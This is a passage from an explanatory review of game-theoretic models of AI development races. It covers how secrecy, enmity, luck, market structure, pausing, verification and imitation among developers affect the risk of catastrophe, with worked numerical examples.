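| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know all |
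|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1.5, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| µ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams | 70% | 75% | 75% |

A higher µ always reduces the danger, because recklessness gives less of an advantage. Armstrong and colleagues thought nobody could do much to change µ, except steer research towards approaches in which cutting corners brings little benefit.

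Less enmity also makes the race safer, or at least no more dangerous, and it changes the ranking of the information settings. At an enmity of 0.5, public information is slightly safer than private, because a trailing team that doesn't much mind losing will let the leader win even when the gap is small. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects. They concede that secrecy about capabilities, which they recommend in some settings, can make trust harder to build.

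Adding teams raises the risk of disaster when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, or when they know everybody's. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 6, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, because five teams are seldom all weak. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend mergers, since splitting teams up would help only in unusual circumstances and only if the new teams could forget what they knew about each other.

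### When luck helps decide the winner

In Armstrong's race, the slightest lead in the score guarantees victory. The danger of a close race depends on this assumption, because it means that a tiny sacrifice of safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, introduced luck. Two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and a state whose score is ahead by L wins with probability

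1 / (1 + exp(−mL))

Here exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 5 and 88 percent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's two-team model.

Their payoffs imply that two states that know they are equally capable will each choose a safety level of 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9, the chance of disaster is zero when m is 2, 56 percent when m is 5 and 78 percent when m is 10.

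Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore disagree with the 2013 paper about secrecy. In their main example (µ = 1.44, e = 0.9), public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6 and safer when it is below. Enmity is high in both models here, so the difference comes entirely from luck. When luck matters a lot, evenly matched rivals gain little by cutting corners, and openness keeps its main benefit of letting a state that is far behind see that recklessness is pointless. In both papers, the race is safest when states don't know even their own capabilities.

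This suggests openness early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and secrecy near the end. The advice is hard to follow because a government would have to know how decisive the race was. Laboratories will also cut corners if they wrongly think that a small lead will decide the outcome, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid progress can raise the risk by encouraging this belief.

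They contrast their results with earlier models of military rivalry, in which better information about a rival usually makes war less likely. Those models describe races to build more weapons of an existing type. In 1958, Samuel Huntington had already distinguished such races from races for new technology, but he thought the main drawback of technology races was that they made existing weapons obsolete sooner.

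Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples are less convincing than their theory. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States rushed to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race under private information, which honest disclosure might have prevented, and the space race as one under public information, because the launch of Sputnik revealed how far the Soviet Union had come. But Khrushchev's boast and the launch came in the same month, and the rocket that carried Sputnik was a version of the Soviet long-range missile. It is hard to see why Soviet capabilities should count as private in the missile race but public in the space race when both relied on versions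 of the same rocket.

The atomic bomb fits better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates narrowed, the United States spent heavily on the project and published less. However, it also entered the Second World War in December 1941, which would also have increased spending and reduced publication.

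Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter, because a state that loses the race may have carried out dangerous tests. In the original example, with teams that know nothing and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 25 to 62.5 percent if the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's. Each state's precautions then determine only half of how safe its own victory is, so it has less reason to take them. Pollution that drifts across borders creates the same problem.

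### Waiting until the technology is safer

A state that has developed a dangerous weapon doesn't have to deploy it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that decide in every period whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, which may rise with time. At level 3, it can deploy without danger. Below that, it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At level 2, it can instead deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Eisenhower made a similar choice when he gave American commanders in Europe the authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, which made it easier to stop an invasion but also easier to start a nuclear war by mistake.

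One of their results is that safety research can backfire. In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead at level 2 and the other is at level 1. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster at each attempt, both states can hold back until the laggard catches up, and even then deploy only the weaker version. If the chance is below about 17 percent, both immediately deploy the most powerful version they have. With the other numbers in the example, if researchers reduce the chance of disaster per attempt from 21 to 16 percent, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 to about 17 percent. Even if they reduced the chance per attempt to 6 percent, the race would be more dangerous than it was at 21 percent.

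Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. The increase is so large because states can only wait or deploy, so a small improvement in safety can tip them from waiting to deploying. The result also assumes that rivals coordinate on the safest equilibrium. If they were going to deploy everything anyway, making it safer could only help, which is why safety research is less likely to backfire when enmity is high.

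A small change to Armstrong's model shows that risk compensation doesn't require the option of waiting. Suppose cutting corners becomes 20 percent less dangerous, so that a team with safety s causes a disaster with probability 0.8(1 − s) instead of 1 − s. In the two-team example without information, teams respond by lowering s from 0.75 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises from 25 to 40 percent.

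Reducing how much precautions slow a team has the opposite effect. If each unit of safety slows a team only half as much as before, the result is the same as doubling µ, and the chance of disaster falls from 25 percent to zero. A government could do this by paying for testing staff or providing shared test facilities. Gan cites a 2023 paper by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager on safety subsidies and the price of computing power. On this reasoning, a subsidy should reduce how much caution slows a team, while a laboratory that only makes reckless systems less likely to fail may encourage more of them.

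Stafford and colleagues also disagree with Armstrong about close races. They find that when enmity is high and even the laggard's technology has a reasonable chance of winning, the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up. They compare such a laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cheating. In one of their examples, a laggard that deploys its best version runs an 11 percent risk of disaster at each attempt, but if it catches up, it can achieve the same performance with a 1 percent risk.

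The two models differ in what a laggard can do. In Armstrong's model with public information, the leader always wins, so a reckless laggard never deploys its system, and a close laggard is dangerous only because it pushes the leader to take more risk. In Stafford's model, the laggard can deploy an immature system itself, and it learns to do so more safely as it catches up.

Armstrong's model supports export controls on advanced chips if they widen the leader's advantage. In Stafford's model, export controls could help by putting a rival so far behind that it gives up, but they could also turn an equal into a desperate laggard. Stafford and colleagues warn against basing policy on this result alone and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. Their results hold in versions of the model where a disaster harms only the state that caused it, and in versions with more than two states.

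### Market structure and computing power

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) give firms limited resources to divide between speed and safety, whereas the teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model do not spend anything. They find that when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more on speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

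A simplified version shows why. Suppose that firms have equal resources, that a firm's chance of winning is proportional to what it spends on speed, and that its AI is safe with a probability equal to the share it spends on safety. If a firm gains nothing from a rival's success, each of n firms spends a share (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of its resources on speed, which is 33 percent with two firms, 44 percent with five and never more than half. A firm benefits from its safety spending only if it wins, and a firm with many rivals will probably lose, so it has less reason to spend on safety.

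This is compatible with Armstrong's finding that extra teams can make a race safer when each knows only its own capability, because the two models add teams in different ways. A new team in Armstrong's model brings its own capability, so the best of five teams is usually more capable than the best of two. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors instead divide existing resources into smaller shares. Their result therefore supports allowing laboratories to merge, but it is less relevant to whether to keep out a newcomer with its own money and staff.

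They also identify a critical number of firms above which firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that gets it. Suppose AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster worth −20 to everyone and otherwise brings its developer 10. Being first is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. But if a rival will build AGI anyway, a firm that stays out expects −8, while one that joins and has an even chance of winning expects −5. This result assumes that a firm suffers from a disaster whether or not it took part. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, the result helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while building it. Bueno de Mesquita told the school that firms may also support regulation because common rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

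Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When the number of firms is below the same critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend part of the extra resources on safety, but above that number it increases the risk. Limiting access to computing power could therefore make an industry with few firms more dangerous, and Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

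The price of computing power may matter for another reason. Suppose the danger depends on how far safety lags behind capability, and doubling a laboratory's computing power multiplies its capability by four but its safety by only two. A tax that halved everyone's computing power would then cut capability to a quarter and safety to a half, so safety would improve relative to capability. If safety benefited more from computing power than capability did, the same tax would increase the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict the effect from the number of firms, but in this example it depends on the technology, so a regulator would need to know about both.

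Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can benefit from committing to caution if its rivals believe the commitment. This can happen in Armstrong's model too. For example, if two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and a public gap of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent and the leader expects a payoff of 0.2. If the leader instead commits to complete safety, the other team overtakes it with a safety of just under 0.9. The leader loses the race but expects about 0.45, because its rival's success is worth half as much to it as its own and is now far more likely. With an enmity of 1, the leader would get nothing from its rival's success, so it would not make the commitment.

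According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a public project that puts safety first could have a similar effect by encouraging private firms to be more careful. The project would add a competitor, but one that doesn't try to outrun the others.

Competition can also cause delay. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), firms rush to deploy when being first brings a large advantage, and more so when their systems share the same technology. But a firm may wait to see what goes wrong with its rivals' systems, and sometimes too few firms enter the market.

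### When safety work also speeds development

All of these models assume that at least some safety work slows development. A reader of *AI arms race*, a collection of posts on the forum LessWrong, objected that teams need a certain amount of safety for their systems to be effective. For example, a coding assistant that deletes its users' files is both unsafe and hard to sell. If every kind of safety work sped up development, each team in Armstrong's model would choose complete safety, and there would be no loss of safety to explain.

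It is more plausible that some precautions save at least as much time as they take and others don't. Suppose that the first half of all safety work doesn't slow a team down, so no team has a reason to go below a safety level of 0.5. In the two-team example with µ = 1.5 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster changes as follows.

| What the teams know | All safety work costs speed | The first half is free |
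|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 25% | 25% |
| Their own capability | 50% | 35% |
| Both capabilities | 52% | 15% |

Public information is now the safest setting instead of the most dangerous. A leader no longer has to fear that its rival will gain ground by dropping all precautions, so it can keep the half of safety that doesn't slow it down and use its whole lead to add more. With a lead of 0.4, it chooses a safety of 0.9 instead of 0.4. Teams that know nothing had already chosen 0.75, so the change makes no difference to them. The claim that ignorance is always safest therefore depends on the assumption that even the most basic precautions slow a team down.

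The effects of enmity and the number of teams hold up better. Among teams that know nothing, five still face more danger than two, although their chance of disaster is 50 percent instead of 70. Less enmity still makes teams more careful wherever they have safety left to trade for speed. How much safety work is free in this sense has to be measured, and probably differs between laboratories and dangers. Work that stops a chatbot from insulting customers may pay for itself long before work that stops it from helping to make a weapon.

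Stafford and colleagues respond to the objection that a design which gives a state the greatest advantage may also reduce some shared risks. They reply that it can still increase others. Their results require only that a powerful version be more dangerous than a weaker, better understood one. Firms may also race for an AGI with a negative expected value even if safety work does not slow them down. That result requires only that some danger remains when everyone has been as careful as possible, and that each firm expects another to go ahead if it holds back.

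## When rivals stop: models of pausing and pacing

In most of the models so far, each developer makes one decision and then learns who won. Real laboratories decide every month whether to continue, and they can see some of what their rivals are doing. A laboratory might stop if it expected its rival to follow within weeks, but not if the rival would take two years to notice. A model can distinguish these cases only if it includes time.

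Fudenberg and Koh published two such models in 2026. Stopping is permanent in *Racing to Ruin* (July) but not in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September).

### When a firm can see its rival stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While the leading firm is still developing, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard rate depends on how advanced the leading firm is. If both firms stop before a disaster, they keep their profits.

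A firm should stop development once the hazard exceeds the proportional gain in profit. Suppose further development raises its profit by 30 percent a year and the hazard is 20 percent a year. Another day of work adds 30/365 percent to all its future profit and destroys, on average, 20/365 percent of it, so the firm continues. The discount rate makes no difference, because both percentages apply to the same future profit.

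The gain, however, depends on the rival. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's profit formulas, progress makes a firm's product more valuable and also wins customers from the other firm. Suppose the first effect is worth 30 percent a year and the second is worth another 50 percent when the firms are level. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at 40 percent a year.

| Who decides when to stop | Years of development | Hazard at that point | Chance of disaster by then |
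|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms bound by an agreement to stop together | 1.0 | 0.30 | 22% |
| One firm whose rival never left the starting line | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Two competing firms, at the latest | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |

The last row is the upper bound. Each firm counts the customers it would win if its rival stood still, although the rival is also advancing and neither wins any. Both continue until the hazard exceeds this supposed gain of 80 percent. They go no further because each can see the other stop. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival, now alone, will have no reason to continue, so its own decision ends the danger. The same reasoning applies to more than two firms.

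The middle row is the lower bound. The last firm to stop has a rival at or beyond the starting line, and in this model a more advanced rival never reduces the proportional gain from further progress. The last firm therefore goes at least as far as a firm whose rival never started, which Fudenberg and Koh call a monopolist. In every equilibrium, the firms either stop together at the upper bound or stop at different times below it. With the numbers in the table, stopping together at the upper bound is an equilibrium, so firms that observe each other perfectly may still run a 78 percent risk of disaster.

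A higher hazard lowers both bounds only because stopping removes the danger. If systems that firms have already built stay dangerous, a firm that stops avoids only the increase in the hazard. It should stop when its proportional gain falls below a threshold equal to the yearly growth of the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the current hazard. Suppose the gain is 0.1, the discount rate is 0.05 and the hazard rises by 0.02 a year. If the hazard is now 0.05, the threshold is 0.02/0.10 = 0.2 and the firm stops. If the hazard is already 0.35, the threshold is 0.02/0.40 = 0.05 and the firm continues. Fudenberg and Koh describe a firm in the second case as having "nothing left to lose".

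### Slow news and little trust

Firms rarely learn at once that a rival has stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the news arrives after a random delay. Until then, the rival keeps gaining on the firm that stopped, and the danger continues. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival has already stopped.

In their numerical example, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 25 percent, and the discount rate is 10 percent. The hazard is 1 a year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year. The table gives the value to a firm of each course of action, in years of current profit.

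| What happens | News takes two years on average | News takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 | 10 |
| The rival stops now and the firm stops when it finds out | 5.5 | 9.6 |
| The firm stops now and the rival stops when it finds out | 3.2 | 9.1 |
| Both race forever | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The firm stops now and the rival never does | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Stopping first is better than racing forever as long as the news takes less than 15 years to arrive, on average. If it takes longer, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The limit is this long because the hazard is so high. With a lower hazard of 0.55, the limit falls to six years.

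When news travels faster than this, every equilibrium in the example ends with both firms stopping, but each would rather stop second. This is a war of attrition, like the one between the last firms in a declining industry. Outlasting the rival gains a firm little if news travels fast. With a delay of a month, the firm gets 9.6 instead of 9.1, compared with 5.5 instead of 3.2 when the delay is two years. Both firms lose heavily while they hold out, so neither holds out for long. Fudenberg and Koh show that when news travels fast enough, the average overshoot past the upper bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

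So far each firm has been sure that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then add a "crazy" type that never stops. It could stand for a government that simply doesn't believe in the danger. With an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on how confident each firm is that the other is rational:

- Below about 9 percent, both firms race forever in every equilibrium.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once and another in which nobody ever stops.
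- Above about 17 percent, an endless race between two rational firms becomes unlikely. At 50 percent confidence, its probability is at most 4.4 percent.

These thresholds are low because racing is almost worthless at such a high hazard. If the hazard is 0.55 instead of 1, an endless race is certain unless a firm is at least about 44 percent sure of its rival, and the intermediate range disappears.

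Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can do harm. Suppose each firm is 8.3 percent sure that the other is rational. If news takes more than 2.3 years, they can stop together, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be too dangerous. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each prefers to wait for proof, so neither stops. If it takes less than seven months, it is worth stopping first and relying on the other to follow. A monitoring scheme that cut the delay from three years to one would therefore make matters worse, although only within a narrow range of trust. If each firm is less than about 5 percent sure, the race never ends, even with instant news.

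### Keeping pace with safety research

Laboratories' pauses have been temporary in practice. If firms can restart, the upper bound in *Racing to Ruin* no longer holds, because rivals could threaten to resume, which might support an earlier stop or prolong a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g. Danger arises only when the leading firm's capability exceeds the threshold, and it persists during a pause until the threshold catches up.

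A firm's profit grows at a rate of α times its own speed minus β times its rival's. If two firms start level at the threshold and both pace, they advance at speed g and never face any danger. If they race, both go at full speed forever.

Let α − β = 0.1, g = 0.5 and the discount rate r = 0.15, and let the hazard above the threshold be constant at λ. If both firms pace, profits grow at a rate of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 a year, so each firm is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 times its current annual profit. If both race, profits grow at a rate of 0.1 a year but may end at any moment, so each firm is worth 1/(0.15 + λ − 0.1) = 1/(0.05 + λ) times its current annual profit. Each firm is worth more when both pace than when both race if λ is above 0.05.

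The firms would make that choice if they decided jointly. A firm deciding alone has to consider what its rival is doing, so α and β matter separately. Let α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, with a hazard of 0.1. If the rival races regardless, its technology soon passes the threshold and creates the danger by itself. A firm that kept to half speed would then be worth only 1/(0.15 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 3.3 years of profit, compared with 6.7 if it raced too. Racing is therefore an equilibrium, although each firm would get 10 if both paced.

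Racing stops being an equilibrium when the yearly hazard λ exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 here. If a firm that leads a racing rival gives up one unit of capability, it loses α, or 0.3, in proportional profit but postpones the danger by 1/(1 − g), or two years. When two years of hazard add up to more than 0.3, the leader gains by slowing down even though its rival keeps racing.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Equilibrium |
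|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 12.5 | 10 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 10 | Both |
| 0.20 | 4 | 10 | Pacing, but not perpetual racing |

At a hazard of 0.10, the firms face the same problem as the two countries in the RAND coordination game. Unlike the countries, the firms can watch each other and adjust, but this does not remove the bad equilibrium.

In all these equilibria, firms' strategies depend only on their present capabilities and the threshold. Strategies could also depend on past behavior, as with a grim trigger. As long as the hazard is no higher than (1 − g)α, this threat can sustain pacing only when pacing already pays more than racing, so it does not change the 0.05 limit. But Fudenberg and Koh show that, with these numbers and a hazard of 0.1, firms using history-dependent strategies can earn more than they would by pacing if they take turns at risky development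 above the threshold. In the model, a disaster harms firms only by reducing their own profits, so cooperation that benefits them may still be too dangerous for everyone else.

In this model, two kinds of safety research have different effects. Work that moves the threshold faster makes restraint easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two limits fall from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06, and at a hazard of 0.1 perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium. Work that only makes it less dangerous to exceed the threshold can make restraint harder. If it cuts the hazard from 0.1 to 0.03 while g stays at 0.5, firms can no longer sustain permanent pacing, and they race until a disaster happens. Stafford and colleagues found the same risk compensation in a different model. Even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, perpetual racing can remain an equilibrium if the hazard grows steadily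 with the distance above the threshold.

Firms can also wait too long to pause. With a hazard of 0.1, two evenly matched firms above the threshold prefer to wait for safety to catch up only if that takes less than about 3.2 years. Safety advances at half the firms' top speed, so each year of racing above the threshold adds a year to the wait. After about 3.2 years of racing, the danger during the pause and the lost growth outweigh the benefit of reaching safety, so the firms keep racing.

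### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

A firm may use a new model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability is hidden, earns nothing and causes no danger until the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly races can therefore build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival knows. If the rival then races too, both move at the same speed and the firm that cheated keeps its lead.

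In the example above, pacing survives a delay of up to about 5.8 years when the hazard is 0.1, but only about one year when it is 0.06 and six months when it is 0.055. When the hazard is 0.15 or more, pacing can survive any delay. On these numbers, a delay of a few months rules out pacing only when pacing was barely worthwhile even without a delay. Secrecy harms pacing much more when rivalry is fiercer. If α is 1 and β is 0.9, their difference is still 0.1, but the longest tolerable delay at a hazard of 0.1 falls from 5.8 years to less than one.

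Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an evaluator working inside the company. They mention METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, as a possible evaluator. Their conclusion could support Amodei's September 2026 call to pace the frontier, but only if the hazard is high enough for firms to benefit from pacing. If the hazard is below 0.05, both firms would do better to race, even if each could see everything the other did.

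### The suicide region

According to David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, no level of danger is high enough to restrain rivals. Two states can each deploy AGI, which is worth V if it is safe. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise both states suffer ruin at a cost of D each. The state that deploys first pays a cost I, and the other gets a share S of the value. Their expected payoffs are

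Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The state prefers to lead once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where a state deploys even though it expects a net loss.

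Let S = 0, π = 0.8 and I = 10. If D is 100, the suicide region runs from V = 12.5 to V = 37.5. When V is 20, for example, the leader expects −14 and the follower −20, so each state would rather lead. If D is 1,000, the region runs from 12.5 to 262.5. A greater danger makes deployment more irrational for both states but does not delay it.

Tan takes the comparison between leading and following from economic models of preemption, in which firms adopt a technology earlier and earlier until being first is worth no more than being second. Preemption is not inevitable even in these models, and Tan cites work by Helen Weeds in which firms racing for a patent both hold back when the technology is uncertain enough, like marathon runners who pace each other before the sprint.

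The cancellation depends on what happens if a state waits. The follower's payoff assumes that the rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of ruin. If neither state deploys, neither suffers ruin, but this outcome does not enter the comparison. Suppose instead that a state expects its rival to deploy with probability q if it holds back, and that both get zero if neither deploys. With S = 0, the state should deploy only if V exceeds

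(I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D)/π

If q is 1, D drops out and the result is the same as Tan's. If q is 0.5, raising D from 100 to 1,000 raises the threshold from 25 to 137.5, so a greater danger does restrain the state. Tan's own comparison with nuclear weapons uses a q of zero, because he assumes that a state survives if it refrains from a first strike. He finds that the threshold for striking rises with D.

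Fudenberg and Koh's results differ from Tan's because in their models a firm's restraint can change what its rival does. The shared catastrophe cannot explain the disagreement, since their models include one too. When restraint cannot influence the rival, *Racing to Ruin* gives the same answer as Tan, that a firm whose rival will never stop does better to race however high the hazard is.

Tan defends his model by saying that it describes a race already under way, in which the rival is accelerating and nobody can deter it. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he describes the alternative to racing as guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty. But a large prize for the winner does not by itself make the rival certain to deploy, because the rival faces the same calculation. When V is 20 and D is 100, a state that expects the other to wait gets 0 by waiting and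 −14 by deploying, so if both expect restraint, both wait. This is again a coordination game, and Tan has analysed its worse equilibrium.

His argument is stronger when a state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If it thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, and the rival is certain to deploy, then with D = 100 it should deploy at any positive value of V. Greater danger then speeds up the race, and it can do so even if the state is not certain that its rival will deploy. With these safety estimates, a larger D hastens deployment whenever q is above two thirds.

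Tan's remedies would help even if he is wrong about q. In the example with D = 100, the two states together gain from deployment only if V exceeds 62.5. Giving the follower 40 percent of the value would raise the leader's threshold to that level. A penalty of 2D on the leader if its system proved unsafe would do the same, though Tan admits that nobody could post collateral worth twice the loss from global ruin. He thinks a smaller penalty would still delay deployment somewhat.

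### Verifying a pause

Arms-control inspectors normally look for a party that is secretly doing more than it agreed to do, as in detecting secret capabilities in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, a firm that has stopped wants its rival to know, so it has a reason to invite inspectors in. However, inspectors who confirm that one project has stopped may miss another that is still running.

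Tan expects verification to calm a race while it shows that both sides are far from AGI, but to destabilize it near the end, when a state that learns its rival is about to deploy might launch its own unsafe system first. He calls this breakout instability and recommends combining verification with a promise to share the prize, so that the state that is behind has less to fear.

An agreement can also weaken over time even when both sides are keeping it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries in which monitoring is costly and either can advance in secret. Cooperation is possible when the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. In one of Gan's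 examples, cooperation is possible only through month 18.9.

Suppose a secret project would need 24 months to reach the frontier today, and that growing computing power halves this time every year. If the other country needs nine months to detect the project and respond, the pause is safe for about 17 months. A treaty that also stopped the growth of computing power would keep the time needed to reach the frontier at 24 months for as long as the treaty lasted.

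## Developers who imitate success, and experiments with human players

A firm in Fudenberg and Koh's models works out the consequences of stopping before it does so. Managers may instead simply copy competitors that are doing well, as players do in evolutionary game theory. Strategies that earn more than their rivals then spread, and they may leave the whole population worse off.

### How copying works

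In the main examples of Han and colleagues, 100 developers race in pairs, each with a fixed strategy. Every so often, one developer compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (the other's payoff − its own)))

The intensity of selection, β, measures how strongly copying depends on success. If β is 0.1, a developer has a 73 percent chance of copying one that earns 10 more, a 95 percent chance of copying one that earns 30 more, and a 27 percent chance of copying one that earns 10 less. Developers also occasionally switch strategy at random, so a strategy that has died out can return. Developers do not forecast what their rivals will do, and in this respect they resemble Richardson's countries more than the governments in the RAND game.

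The race has W steps. A safe developer completes one step per round and pays a cost, c, for its precautions. An unsafe developer pays nothing and completes s steps per round, where s is greater than 1. In each round the two developers share a market in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish takes a large prize, B. A developer that is always unsafe loses all its earnings with probability p, and one that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk. Customers may also discover that a product is unsafe and refuse to buy it in that round.

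There are three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then repeating whatever the rival did in the previous round.

### When unsafe development spreads

Suppose the prize is 10,000, the race has 100 steps and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast. Market income is then too small to matter. Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds, so each earns 50 per round. Two unsafe ones finish after about 67 rounds and would each earn 75 per round if there were no setbacks. The table shows average earnings per round at different levels of risk.

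| Risk of a setback | Safe against safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against unsafe | Which tends to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 0 | 60 | unsafe |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 0 | 30 | unsafe |
| 70% | 50 | 45 | 0 | 22.5 | unsafe |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 | safe |

The developers face a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is 60 percent and a coordination game when it is 70 percent. Unsafe development still tends to spread at 70 percent, because in a population split evenly between the two strategies, an unsafe developer's average payoff is about 34 and a safe one's is 25. At 90 percent, the safe developer does better, with an average payoff of 25 against about 11.

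For a speed gain of s, safety is better for all the developers when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/s, but it tends to spread only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). When s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. At risks between them, a regulator who enforced safety would make every developer better off. Conditionally safe developers do not change the thresholds in a short race, because their unsafe rivals gain a lead in the first round and keep it. With five developers in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer, who then wins.

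### When regulation would do harm

If the risk is 20 percent, developers earn 60 each when all are unsafe and 50 when all are safe. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator who enforced safety in such a race would reduce welfare.

This conclusion depends on measuring payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones only because they collect the prize after 67 rounds instead of 100. Finishing sooner is an advantage if they can then start another race. If the prize comes only once and its date doesn't matter, two unsafe developers have a lower expected payoff than two safe ones at any level of risk, and regulating a short race never does this kind of harm.

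Welfare here also means the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues find the same thresholds for a short race when an unsafe developer's setback also destroys its safe rival's earnings. This is a weak test of shared risk because the safe rival has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left to lose, and because the model includes nobody outside the race.

In a long race the prize is so distant that income from the market matters more, and developers can be too cautious for their own good. Suppose the market is worth 4 per round, precautions cost 1, customers discover unsafe work half the time and the risk of a setback is 20 percent. Against a safe rival, a developer earns 1 per round by being safe and 0.96 by being unsafe. Against an unsafe rival, it earns 1.8 by being safe and 1.2 by being unsafe. Each developer therefore chooses safety whatever its rival does, although each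 would earn 1.2 instead of 1 if both were unsafe. Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking in such cases, for instance by monitoring less. The argument for this again leaves out any harm to customers and bystanders.

### Developers with unequal connections

Han and colleagues let any developer meet any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed developers on a network, where each raced against and copied only its neighbours. Giving every developer four neighbours on a grid made almost no difference. Unsafe development became much less common in short races when a few developers, the hubs, had far more connections than the rest.

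This may be because being copied lowers an unsafe hub's earnings but raises a safe hub's. At a risk of 60 percent, an unsafe hub earns 60 from each safe neighbour, but only 30 once that neighbour has copied it. A safe hub's earnings from a neighbour rise from zero to 50 when the neighbour becomes safe. The benefit depends on hubs earning more in total because they compete in more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, the benefit almost disappeared.

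They also made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In short races where safety was better for everyone, converting them sharply reduced unsafe development elsewhere. In long races, making only the best-connected developer permanently safe, 0.1 percent of the population, was usually enough to make everyone safe, even when the developers would have earned more by taking risks. A regulator might therefore achieve a lot by concentrating on a few influential companies. However, these simulations had between 100 and 1,024 developers, whereas only a handful of laboratories compete at the frontier. The simulated developers also differed only in their connections, not in their capabilities.

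### An experiment with people

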